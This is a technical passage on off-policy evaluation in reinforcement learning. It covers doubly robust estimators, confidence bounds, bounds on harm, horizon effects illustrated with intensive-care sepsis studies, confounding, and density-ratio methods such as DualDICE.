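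More recent results show that the approximation can fail when the new policy differs from the logging policy. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates performance from a fitted table of transition probabilities. To measure uncertainty, it uses the table to simulate new logs and recomputes the estimate on each. The paper tests this method on a grid where a walker must reach a goal without falling off a cliff, and counts how many of 100 nominal 95% intervals contain the true value.

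| Number of trajectories | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated logs, on-policy data | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Simulated logs, data from a different policy | 72% | 86% | 88% | 95% |
| Resampled trajectories, data from a different policy | 93% | 99% | 94% | 93% |

With 50 trajectories, an interval labelled 95% failed to contain the true value more than a quarter of the time, and the analyst could not have detected this from the interval. Resampling whole trajectories was much more reliable, but with 50 trajectories its intervals averaged 944 points wide, in a task where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50 points.

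### Doubly robust estimation

Importance sampling ignores anything an analyst could predict about outcomes. A *doubly robust* estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the weighted data only to correct it. For a single decision in state s, with logged action a and reward r, the estimate is

Σₐ′ π(a′ | s) r̂(s, a′) + w × (r − r̂(s, a))

where r̂ is the model's predicted reward. The first part is the prediction for the new policy. The second is the model's error on the logged action, reweighted. On average over the logged actions, w × r̂(s, a) equals the first part, so the predictions cancel and the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. This holds if the logging probabilities are known and the model was fitted to separate data. If the analyst has to estimate the logging probabilities too, the estimate still approaches the truth as data accumulate, provided that *either* they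 or the reward model are right, hence the name.

The gain from the doubly robust estimate depends on what the analyst estimates. In the glucose example, suppose the model's predicted risks are correct, 0.20 after a raise and 0.01 otherwise. With 10,000 logged decisions, the standard error of the estimated rate of low readings falls only from 0.013 with plain reweighting to 0.011 with the doubly robust estimate. If the analyst instead estimates the rate of readings that are *not* low, the standard error is still 0.011 with the doubly robust estimate but 0.024 with plain reweighting, because most of the large weights now multiply a 1 instead of a 0.

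Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last step:

Gₜ = v̂(sₜ) + wₜ × (rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ − q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

Here wₜ is the weight for step t alone, q̂ is the predicted reward from step t to the end, v̂ is the average of q̂ over the new policy's actions, and G is zero after the last step. If q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula becomes a form of importance sampling that weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. Jiang and Li prove that a better q̂ reduces the variance. But even a perfect q̂ leaves the variance that comes from chance in the environment, which is why the gain for low readings was so small.

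The correction can also make the estimate negative. A raise with no low reading contributes 0.181 + 9 × (0 − 0.20) = −1.62 to the estimated rate of low readings. The lowest possible value then depends on the largest possible weight, and truncating from above does not remove that dependence. Jiang and Li consider strict confidence intervals usually too pessimistic and use normal approximations instead. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps a strict guarantee by capping the prediction at k/w, so no term falls below −k. A larger k lets the bound benefit more from a good model when there are many records, but loosens it when there are few.

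A current version of the idea replaces the reward model with a generative model that simulates whole trajectories. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) fits such a model to half the logs, runs the new policy in it, and corrects the result with weighted returns from the other half. The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, the method reduced the width of the 95% interval from 1.58 to 1.19. On hospital records of potassium treatment, where the generative model was poor, the interval was 1.19 wide with or without the simulated data, and the true value was 0.746. Simply adding the simulated trajectories to the real ones gave an interval only 0.008 wide, which missed the true value.

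Mandyam and colleagues also measured the effect of wrong logging probabilities in an inventory problem with 11 equally likely actions. With the right probabilities, 96% of their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. When they changed ten of the probabilities by 0.02 from the correct value of 0.091, only 82% did. An analyst inferring clinicians' habits from records could easily make errors of that size.

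### Newer bounds

A common way to limit the effect of large weights is to divide the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This *self-normalised* estimate always lies between the smallest and largest logged return, but it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just the logged return. As Hanna and colleagues point out, the estimate therefore starts at the logging policy's performance and moves towards the new policy's as data accumulate. The shared denominator also makes the terms depend on one another. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* that this dependence is one reason why so few finite-sample guarantees exist for the estimate.

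Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, replace the hard threshold with a logarithm. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 chosen in advance, their method gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ (1/n) Σᵢ ln(1 + λXᵢ)/λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn)

The proof is short and requires no upper limit on the weights. The product ∏(1 + λXᵢ) is non-negative and has average (1 + λJ)ⁿ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ times that average with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and using ln(1 + λJ) ≤ λJ gives the bound. With n = 100,000 and λ = 1/√n, the bound counts a weighted return of 316 as 219, and one of 10^9.4 as about 5,000.

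Sakhi and colleagues study single decisions, but their proof also applies to weighted returns of whole trajectories, because it requires only independent, non-negative values with the same mean. To compare bounds, they turned a classification dataset into a decision problem and measured the gap between each bound and the true performance, as a percentage of that performance.

| Bound | 256 records | 16,384 records |
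|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | 100% | 26% |
| Truncated weights with empirical Bernstein | 92% | 14% |
| Implicit exploration (adds a constant to the logging probability) | 37% | 4.1% |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 36% | 3.5% |

The self-normalised bound was vacuous at 256 records. Most of the progress came before logarithmic smoothing, which gives only slightly tighter bounds than implicit exploration, though Sakhi and colleagues prove that they are never looser for the same λ.

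These bounds are valid only if the analyst fixes the number of records beforehand. A hospital that computes a bound every month and releases the policy the first time the bound looks good gets many chances to be wrong. *Confidence sequences* allow this kind of monitoring because, with probability at least 1 − δ, their bounds hold simultaneously for every sample size. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) introduced them for single-decision problems by treating evaluation as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the new policy's average reward is greater than some number ν. Each record multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(X − ν), where X is the weighted reward and λ is chosen before the gambler sees the record. If ν is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest ν for which the wealth has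 not yet reached 1/δ.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to logging policies that change as they learn. Their bounds adapt to the variance in the data and do not use the largest possible weight. In their example, most patients get a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group gets it with probability 1/1,000. If the new policy treats everyone, nearly all treated patients in the logged data have a weight of 5, so a bound based on the largest weight, 1,000, would be needlessly wide.

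Recent work relaxes other conditions, again for single decisions. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) handles logs that arrive in successive batches. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) gives guarantees that can hold even when the weighted rewards have infinite variance. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the whole distribution of a policy's outcomes, not just the average.

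### Bounding harm

The bounds so far show that a return is high enough. A developer who wants to show that harm is rare might reweight the recorded harm in the same way and look for an upper bound. The resulting bound can be badly wrong when the logs do not cover the new policy's actions.

Suppose the logging policy always takes action A, which never causes harm, and the new policy takes A 70% of the time and an untried action B 30% of the time. Every record has weight 0.7/1 = 0.7. The weighted harm is 0.7 × 0 = 0, so the new policy looks safe, although B might harm every patient who receives it. Reweighting *success*, meaning the absence of harm, instead gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The success rate is therefore at least 0.7, and the harm rate at most 0.3, whatever B does. Self-normalising divides 0.7 by the average weight, also 0.7, which gives a success rate of 1 and no longer accounts for the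 possible harm from B.

Trajectories missing from the logs count as zero in the estimate. When zero is the worst possible outcome, this can only make the estimate too low, which is why Thomas and colleagues can prove in their 2015 evaluation paper that their lower bound stays valid without coverage. When zero is the best outcome, as with harm, the same omission makes the policy look safer than it is. To avoid this, one can compute a lower bound on the average of 1 − harm and subtract it from 1, which gives an upper bound on average harm. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call this the "mirroring trick" and credit its first use in off-policy evaluation to Thomas and colleagues.

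Truncation has the same one-sided effect. Capping large weighted returns at c makes a bound on success more cautious, but applying the same cap to weighted harms removes evidence of harm. The reward scale also matters. If an ordinary episode scores 0 and severe hypoglycaemia scores −1, missing trajectories count as ordinary episodes, so the analyst has to rescale the returns to make the worst case 0 before weighting them.

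Doubly robust estimates lose this protection unless the analyst limits the model's influence. In the example with A and B, the estimated success rate is 0.7 plus 0.3 times the model's prediction for B, and the log has no record to correct that prediction. A model trained only on successes will probably predict success for B too.

A log may not contain B even if the logging policy sometimes takes it. If B occurs in one record in 1,000 and the new policy always takes it, a log of 500 records has a 61% chance of containing no B. Every weighted harm is then zero, and so is the sample variance, so a t-test or a bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero on the harm. The same log gives a lower bound of zero on success, which is true but uninformative. The gamma-distribution test examined only lower bounds, which become more cautious when the sample misses the tail, so it provides little evidence about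 how often these methods would understate harm.

In the glucose example, mirroring nearly doubles the standard error of plain reweighting, from 0.013 to 0.024, though an accurate doubly robust model restores the lost precision. Gaps in the data weaken the bound more than mirroring does, because the bound counts everything the logs do not cover as harm. If more than 1% of episodes under a new policy would include one of the large rate changes missing from the insulin data, no number of these records can bring the bound on severe hypoglycaemia down to 1%.

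## How fast does the bound weaken over long sequences of decisions?

Actions missing from the log weaken a bound even when there is only one decision. Long trajectories weaken it further because the importance weight multiplies one ratio for every decision. Even if the new policy differs only moderately from the logging policy at each step, the log can contain almost no usable evidence about it after ten steps.

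### Why the weights spread exponentially

Write r = π(a)/π₀(a) for the ratio at one decision. Under the logging policy, r averages 1, and its variance is the *chi-squared divergence* between the two policies:

χ² = Σₐ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

The *second moment* of r, which is the average of r², is therefore 1 + χ². If the ratios at T decisions are independent and have the same distribution, the average of the squared product equals the product of the average squares. The weight w of a whole trajectory then satisfies

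E[w²] = (1 + χ²)^T

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* and point out that even a mild mismatch at each step makes the second moment grow exponentially. In real data the ratios depend on the patient's state, so the growth is less regular, but the weight is still the product of the ratios at each step.

The *effective sample size* converts this growth into a number of trajectories. Suppose returns have the same variance σ² whatever their weights. An average with weights w₁, …, wₙ then has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², which is also the variance of a plain average of

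(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

on-policy returns. Since the weights average 1, this is roughly n / E[w²] in a large enough log.

For example, suppose the logging policy takes action B with probability 0.1 and action A otherwise, while a new policy takes B with probability 0.5. The ratio is 5 for B and 5/9 for A, so the one-step second moment is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 25/81 = 25/9. After 10 decisions, the second moment is (25/9)^10, or about 27,351, and 100,000 logged trajectories have an effective sample size of about 4. A more cautious policy that takes B with probability 0.2 has a one-step second moment of 10/9, so its second moment grows much more slowly with the number of decisions.

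| Decisions | Second moment, B half the time | 100,000 trajectories are worth | Second moment, B a fifth of the time | 100,000 trajectories are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 36,000 | 1.1 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 27,351 | 4 | 2.9 | 35,000 |
| 28 | 2.7 × 10¹² | less than 1 | 19 | 5,200 |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10⁴⁴ | less than 1 | 37,650 | 3 |

An analyst who wants an effective sample size of at least a tenth of the log can let the new policy raise B's probability from 0.10 to about 0.25 if there are 10 decisions, but only to about 0.15 if there are 100. Even with few decisions, the effective sample size can be small if individual ratios are very large. The stroke patients in Rhee's study had only two decisions each, yet the effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort.

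### Trajectories that the log does not contain

An effective sample size calculated from a log can be much too optimistic. In the 10-step example with the bolder policy, more than 90% of the mean squared weight of 27,351 comes from trajectories with eight or more B's, and the logging policy produces only about one of these in 2.7 million. A log of 100,000 trajectories will almost certainly contain none. If it contains one trajectory with seven B's and typical numbers of the others, the sample formula gives an effective sample size of about 43 instead of 4. Removing that one trajectory raises the result to about 196, even though it is the most informative record in the log.

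No other estimator can make up for the missing trajectories without further assumptions. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, prove this by comparing two environments that differ only where the log may have no data. Here, suppose the return after seven or more B's is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, and all other returns are the same. The new policy produces such trajectories 17% of the time, so its true performance differs by 0.17 between the two environments. A log of 100,000 trajectories has a 40% chance of containing none of them. When it contains none, any method must give the same answer in both environments and be wrong by at least 0.086 in one of them. The root-mean-square error in the worse environment is therefore at least 0.054, whereas 100,000 on-policy trajectories would reduce it to 0.0016 or less.

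This argument allows the return to depend in any way on the whole sequence of actions. If the recorded state captures everything relevant about the past, an analyst can instead compare how often the two policies visit each state. Wang and colleagues' variance formula for a fitted model then sums one squared ratio per step instead of multiplying ratios across steps.

### Per-decision weights, clipping and self-normalisation

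*Per-decision weighting* multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that point. The estimate remains unbiased because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. In the example, the weight on a reward at step 3 has a second moment of (25/9)³, or about 21, instead of 27,351. This helps a glucose policy, which receives a reward after every reading, but changes nothing if the only reward is survival at the end.

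*Clipping* caps the weights, whereas the truncated bound of Thomas and colleagues caps weighted returns. A cap of 100 reduces the second moment in the example from 27,351 to about 20, but it also lowers the estimate. If every return is 1, the clipped estimate averages 0.54 instead of 1, because most of the trajectories the new policy would produce have capped weights. As with truncation, this bias is safe for a lower bound on success but not for an estimate of harm.

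*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights, so it gives exactly 1 if every return is 1. In the same example, plain importance sampling of 100,000 trajectories has a standard error of 0.52. But self-normalisation biases the estimate towards whatever the heavily weighted trajectories in the log have in common. The estimate also stays within the range of the logged returns, so it looks plausible even when two or three patients determine it.

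### The sepsis study

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried these methods on records of 19,275 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. At 4-hour intervals, a policy chose one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid and one of five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. An average stay had 13 intervals.

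The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had no data on what happens to them without treatment, so an option that doctors rarely tried looked better than options with known poor results.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary details of how the data were clustered. Gottesman and colleagues summarised each patient's condition by assigning the current measurements to one of 100 clusters. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%.

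They then split the patients at random 50 times, learned a policy from 80% of them and evaluated it on the rest. Per-decision and doubly robust estimates without self-normalisation were wrong by many orders of magnitude, although the true value had to lie between −100 and +100. A fitted model of the patients gave much steadier but implausibly high values. With the study's discounting of later rewards, a value of about 50 corresponds to no deaths, yet the model's estimates reached about 70. Actual mortality was 21%. Rhee found a similar problem in the stroke data, where learning algorithms' estimates of their own policies' values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separately fitted evaluation model.

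Self-normalised estimates at least fell within a believable range. In the doubly robust version, which uses the same optimistic model, the learned policy appeared to beat the physicians. Without the model, the advantage disappeared, and the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. The estimate for that policy gives non-zero weight only to patients who received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with. Importance weights should correct for this by counting the few untreated severe cases heavily, but they cannot if the log has no such cases or if the recorded state does not show which cases are severe.

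Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. The policy recommends a single action at each step, so a patient has a non-zero weight only if the doctors chose the recommended action every time. Since the 25 may have unequal weights, the effective sample size from the formula above would be at most 25. Even under the policy that always picks the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight.

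The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, because a longer stay gives the policy and the physicians more chances to disagree. They stayed for an average of 3.7 intervals, or about 15 hours, compared with 52 hours for the whole group. If all 25 had survived and had equal weights, the 95% upper bound on mortality would still be 11%, and it would rest almost entirely on patients with short stays. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always inspecting the distribution of the weights, keeping policies close to what physicians already do, and evaluating policies that give some probability to several actions.

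### Longer time steps

Making decisions less often reduces the number of ratios. The 4-hour step became standard through the AI Clinician, a sepsis-treatment policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared it with steps of 1, 2 and 8 hours, using the same procedure and the same 18,377 intensive care stays. The records covered up to 80 hours per patient, and the test set contained about 2,760 stays. Under the clinicians' care, 94.1% of patients survived.

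| Step length | Decisions in 80 hours | Effective sample size | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% |
| 2 hours | 40 | 81 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% |
| 8 hours | 10 | 306 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% |

The table shows policies that Sun and Tang learned and tested at the same step length. Every interval includes the clinicians' 94.1%, so none of the four results shows an improvement.

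The effective sample size shrinks far more slowly than the exponential formula implies, partly because of choices in the evaluation. Sun and Tang mixed each learned policy with 10% of the estimated clinicians' policy, so that a disagreement reduced a patient's weight without making it zero. They also capped the weights at 1.438^T, which is 38 for 10 decisions but about 4 trillion for 80. Finally, they selected policies whose effective sample size on separate validation data exceeded a cutoff, set by hand at 40 for 1-hour steps and 275 for 8-hour steps. A policy not selected this way could be supported by much less data.

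Longer steps also change what the analyst is evaluating. A policy that acts every 8 hours cannot respond to a fall in blood pressure in the second hour, and the estimate assumes that nobody else does. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports a simulated trial and finds that forcing irregular clinical decisions into a fixed schedule can produce policies that adapt poorly when the timing varies. An evaluation on records with the same fixed schedule cannot detect this weakness, however large its effective sample size.

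### Why the log cannot rule out confounding

Confounding is a further difficulty, and it would remain even with unlimited data and perfect coverage. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from sepsis care. Its learned policy consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last 10 hours. One reason was that families, after talking to the physician, often decided to stop extraordinary measures, and the training data did not include these decisions. The data show only that treatment stopped and the patient died, which makes continued treatment look more effective than it is.

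Confounding can also make a bad policy pass an informal check. Several studies of learned treatment policies plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the two agreed, which seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues found similar U-shaped curves for a policy that never treats anyone and for one that chooses doses at random. For the never-treat policy, the difference is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses.

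Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) use a small example in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* to show how this bias grows with the horizon. Suppose half of all patients have a hidden trait that guarantees recovery, the other half never recover, and the drug does nothing. At each of 10 decisions, doctors give the drug with probability 2/3 to patients with the trait and 1/3 to the others. A patient with the trait is then 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as one without it to receive the drug all 10 times. Even with unlimited data, importance sampling would estimate a 99.9% recovery rate for always giving the drug, when the true rate is 50%.

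In a second hospital, no trait is hidden and the drug works. Doctors there choose each sequence of treatments as often as doctors in the first hospital do, and each sequence leads to recovery as often as it appears to in the first hospital's log. The two hospitals' logs therefore have the same distribution, and so does any statistic computed from them, including any test for confounding. But in the second hospital, always giving the drug really does lead to recovery in 99.9% of cases. To tell the hospitals apart, an analyst needs information from outside the log, such as a clinician's account of how doctors choose treatment or an experiment that assigns it at random.

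### Bounds that allow for some confounding

*Sensitivity analysis* determines how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues measure this strength by a number Γ ≥ 1. For two patients with identical records but different hidden factors, the odds of receiving one action instead of another may differ by a factor of at most Γ. In the ineffective drug example, the odds are 2 to 1 for patients with the trait and 1 to 2 for the others, so Γ = 4. A weaker trait with Γ = 1.5 would still make the drug appear to work in 88% of cases after 10 decisions.

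If returns cannot be negative and a hidden factor affects only one decision, dividing the importance sampling estimate by Γ gives a valid lower bound, apart from sampling error. With Γ = 1.5, an estimate of 0.80 gives a bound of 0.53. Correcting for 10 decisions in the same way means dividing by 1.5^10, or about 58, which lowers the bound to 0.014. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also reports that bounds allowing confounding at every decision widen exponentially with the horizon.

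Namkoong and colleagues get more useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. Their example is the decision to give antibiotics when a patient arrives at hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition may delay the diagnosis of sepsis at that point, but later treatment follows standard protocols. Their bound is tighter than dividing by Γ because it uses the fact that a hidden factor cannot reduce every patient's correct weight at once, since if some outcomes are less common than they appear, others must be more common.

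One test used a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions to compare policies with and without immediate antibiotics, on data with a true Γ of 5. The new bound showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple correction showed this only up to 1.75. The method still relies on importance weights, and beyond 10 steps too few trajectories matched the new policy.

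The assumption of one confounded decision does not suit fluid and vasopressor doses, which doctors revise throughout a stay. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, allow hidden factors at every decision but require them to be "memoryless", meaning that the recorded state accounts for any link between past and present hidden factors. This prevents the bias from compounding as it does with a permanent trait. Under some technical conditions, the assumption implies that earlier records do not help predict the next state once the current one is known. In real sepsis data they did help, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou added the two previous states to the current one.

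They measured confounding with a related number, Λ, which limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment from the odds given the record alone. To find plausible values, they removed each recorded variable in turn and calculated how much the treatment odds changed. The 90th percentile of these changes was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48. As Λ increased, the recommended treatments moved from fluids alone towards vasopressors, so the preferred treatment depended on how much confounding the analyst assumed.

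This calibration assumes that hidden factors are no stronger than recorded ones. A family's decision to stop treatment probably violates that assumption, since it can reduce the odds of further treatment almost to zero. The decision also persists, so it is not memoryless unless the record reflects it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou acknowledge that nobody can rule out lasting hidden factors in advance, and they tested such a factor in a simulation with five decisions. An ordinary learning method produced a policy worth −2.34, and their method with Λ = 3 improved this to −1.86. Always choosing the moderate treatment would have been worth 0.

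The choice of Λ therefore has to come from judgement or from other data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes this choice as a matter of policymakers' prior beliefs, but also shows how an experiment can inform it. In a study of a job-training programme, officials assigned eligibility at random, but people chose whether to take part. The random assignment gave separate bounds on the programme's effect, which served as a benchmark for how much confounding to allow in the rest of the analysis.

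## Can estimating how often each state is visited avoid the horizon problem?

A trajectory's importance weight is a product of ratios, one for every action since the start, but a reward usually depends only on the current state and action. Two patients with the same condition and the same dose have the same prospects, even if one got there by a route that the new policy would rarely take. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, used this fact to replace the product with a single *density ratio*, which is how often the new policy visits a state-action pair divided by how often the logged data contain it.

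### One ratio per state-action pair

Let J(π) be the new policy's average reward per decision, d_π(s, a) the share of its decisions that involve action a in state s, and d_D(s, a) the same share in the logged data. Then

J(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) r(s, a) = Σ d_D(s, a) × [d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)] × r(s, a)

An analyst who knows the ratio in brackets can multiply each logged reward by it and take the average.

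Suppose, for illustration, that a patient is always in one of two states, normal (N) or unstable (U). In N, a large dose leads to U half the time and a small dose never does. The logging policy gives the large dose in 10% of these cases and the new policy gives it in 60%. Both policies treat patients in U the same way, and 55% of those patients are still in U at the next decision. In the long run, patients spend 10% of their time in U under the logging policy and 40% under the new one. The ratio of these shares is 0.4/0.1 = 4 in U and 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 in N, and its second moment is

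0.1 × 4² + 0.9 × (2/3)² = 2.0

If decisions were independent, 100,000 logged ones would be as informative as about 50,000 on-policy ones, whatever the horizon. By contrast, the second moment of the trajectory weight for patients who start in N is about 10,650 after 10 decisions and 80 billion after 28. The state ratios alone are sufficient if the reward depends only on the state. If it also depends on the dose, the analyst multiplies the state ratio by the action ratio for the current decision. This raises the second moment to 3.1, but it still does not grow with the horizon.

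Liu and colleagues give an example in which the two policies visit every state equally often. The states form a circle, and the logging policy steps clockwise with some probability, say 0.6, and counterclockwise otherwise. The new policy swaps these probabilities. The only correction needed is one action ratio, which has a second moment of 1.17, while the trajectory weight for 100 steps has a second moment of about 5 million.

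They also show that the density ratio for a given pair at a given step is the average importance weight of all trajectories in which that pair occurs at that step. Averaging removes the variation between different routes to the same pair, and this variation has no bearing on the reward.

### The flow equation

The analyst can count visits in the logs, but nobody has run the new policy, so d_π is unknown. It must still satisfy a balance condition, because a patient can be in a state only by starting there or by arriving from some state at the previous step.

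Most versions of the method use a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a visit at step t counts γᵗ as much as one at the start. If Pₜ(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t under the new policy, the discounted visit frequency is

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pₜ(s)

where the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The term for t = 0 is (1 − γ)d₀(s), where d₀ describes how patients arrive. Every later term depends on the step before it, because Pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Pₜ(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a). Substituting this into the sum and taking out one factor of γ gives the *flow equation*:

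d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ d_π(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

The left side is the time spent in s′ and the right side is the flow into it. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the first term disappears. In the example, the flow into U is then 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.40, which equals the time spent in U.

An analyst can make the same check from logged transitions. Moves from N to U make up 4.5% of them, all after a large dose, so each has weight 2/3 × 6 = 4. Stays in U make up 5.5% and also have weight 4. The weighted flow into U is 4 × (4.5% + 5.5%) = 40%, which matches the weighted time in U. Wrong ratios fail this check. If the ratio were 1 in both states, the flow into U would be 6 × 4.5% + 5.5% = 32.5%, but the time in U would be only 10%.

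We can solve the equation by hand when there are only two states. In a real log, an exact state may occur only once, so we can't average over the transitions that lead to it. Liu and colleagues instead multiply the mismatch at each transition by a *test function* f(s′) and average over the whole log. With the true ratio, this average is zero for every test function, so their algorithm searches for the ratio whose worst average over a large set of test functions is closest to zero.

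In a test on a simulated taxi with 2,000 possible states, the estimates were almost as accurate as averages of on-policy data. They improved as trajectories got longer, whereas importance sampling got worse. But the method still uses the action ratio at each transition, so it requires logs from a single policy with known action probabilities.

### How DualDICE finds the ratio

Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that requirement. (DICE is short for "distribution correction estimation".) Suppose first that the analyst could observe the new policy's visits. The density ratio would then be the function x that minimises

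½ E_D[x(s, a)²] − E_π[x(s, a)]

where E_D is an average over the logged pairs and E_π an average over the new policy's discounted visits. Each pair contributes ½ d_D x² − d_π x, which is smallest when d_D x = d_π, so x = d_π/d_D. For state U in the example, ½ × 0.1x² − 0.4x is smallest at x = 4.

The term E_π[x] still requires running the new policy. Nachum and colleagues eliminate it by treating x as if it were a reward. Let ν(s, a) be the total discounted x that the new policy would collect after taking action a in state s. Then

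ν(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the new policy's action there. As with any reward, the average of x over discounted visits equals 1 − γ times the discounted total from the start of a trajectory, so E_π[x] = (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]. This depends only on the initial states, which the logs contain. Writing x in terms of ν gives the DualDICE objective, which the algorithm minimises over ν:

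½ E_D[ (ν(s, a) − γ E[ν(s′, a′)])² ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

For γ < 1, every bounded x corresponds to exactly one ν, so this is the original problem in a different notation and has the same solution. At the optimum ν*,

ν*(s, a) − γ E[ν*(s′, a′)] = d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

The objective requires only the pairs and next states, which the logs supply, and a′, which the new policy's software can output without anyone taking the action. The analyst doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities because d_D already depends on how often that policy chose each action.

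One practical difficulty is that the square contains an average over next states, while the log usually has only one next state for each pair. Squaring a single noisy value adds its variance to the result. Nachum and colleagues avoid this with the identity ½y² = max over ζ of (yζ − ½ζ²), where the maximum is at ζ = y. The problem becomes

min over ν, max over ζ: E_D[ (ν(s, a) − γν(s′, a′)) ζ(s, a) − ½ζ(s, a)² ] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

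The next state no longer appears inside a square, so one sampled next state per state-action pair gives an unbiased estimate of the objective. Two neural networks can represent ν and ζ, and at the solution ζ is the density ratio. The performance estimate is the average of ζ(s, a) × r over the log.

Nachum and colleagues assume that the true ratio has a finite upper limit. Their bound on the mean squared error then has three terms. The first depends on how well the networks can represent the solution, and the second on how close the optimiser gets to it. Only the third shrinks with more data, at a rate of 1/√N for N logged transitions.

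On the taxi task, where the equations could be solved exactly, DualDICE was about as accurate as a method that minimises the error in the flow equation directly. With neural networks, DualDICE gave good estimates for a pole-balancing task and a simulated robot arm. The direct method was much less accurate, and on the robot arm it was too unstable to learn anything. The two methods estimate the same quantity, so DualDICE's advantage in these tests came from easier optimisation.

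### What the related methods change

DualDICE becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) made undiscounted averages possible by minimising a measure of the difference between the two sides of the flow equation. When γ = 1, any multiple of the true ratio satisfies the equation, including zero everywhere, so GenDICE adds a penalty when the ratios do not average 1 over the log.

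GenDICE also has to keep every ratio non-negative, for instance by squaring a network's output. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *GradientDICE*, show that this can make the optimiser stop at a wrong answer. Their example has one state and two actions, which both policies choose equally often, so both true ratios are 1. Yet all the gradients are zero at a point where both estimated ratios are 0. GradientDICE instead uses a weighted squared distance, which does not require restricting the ratios to be non-negative. It provably converges when the ratio is a linear function of fixed features, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

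Uehara, Huang and Jiang (2019), in *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation*, kept the test functions of Liu and colleagues but applied them to state-action pairs, which also makes logging probabilities unnecessary. Their *minimax weight learning* judges a candidate ratio w by

L(w, f) = E_D[ w(s, a) (γ f(s′, a′) − f(s, a)) ] + (1 − γ) E[f(s₀, a₀)]

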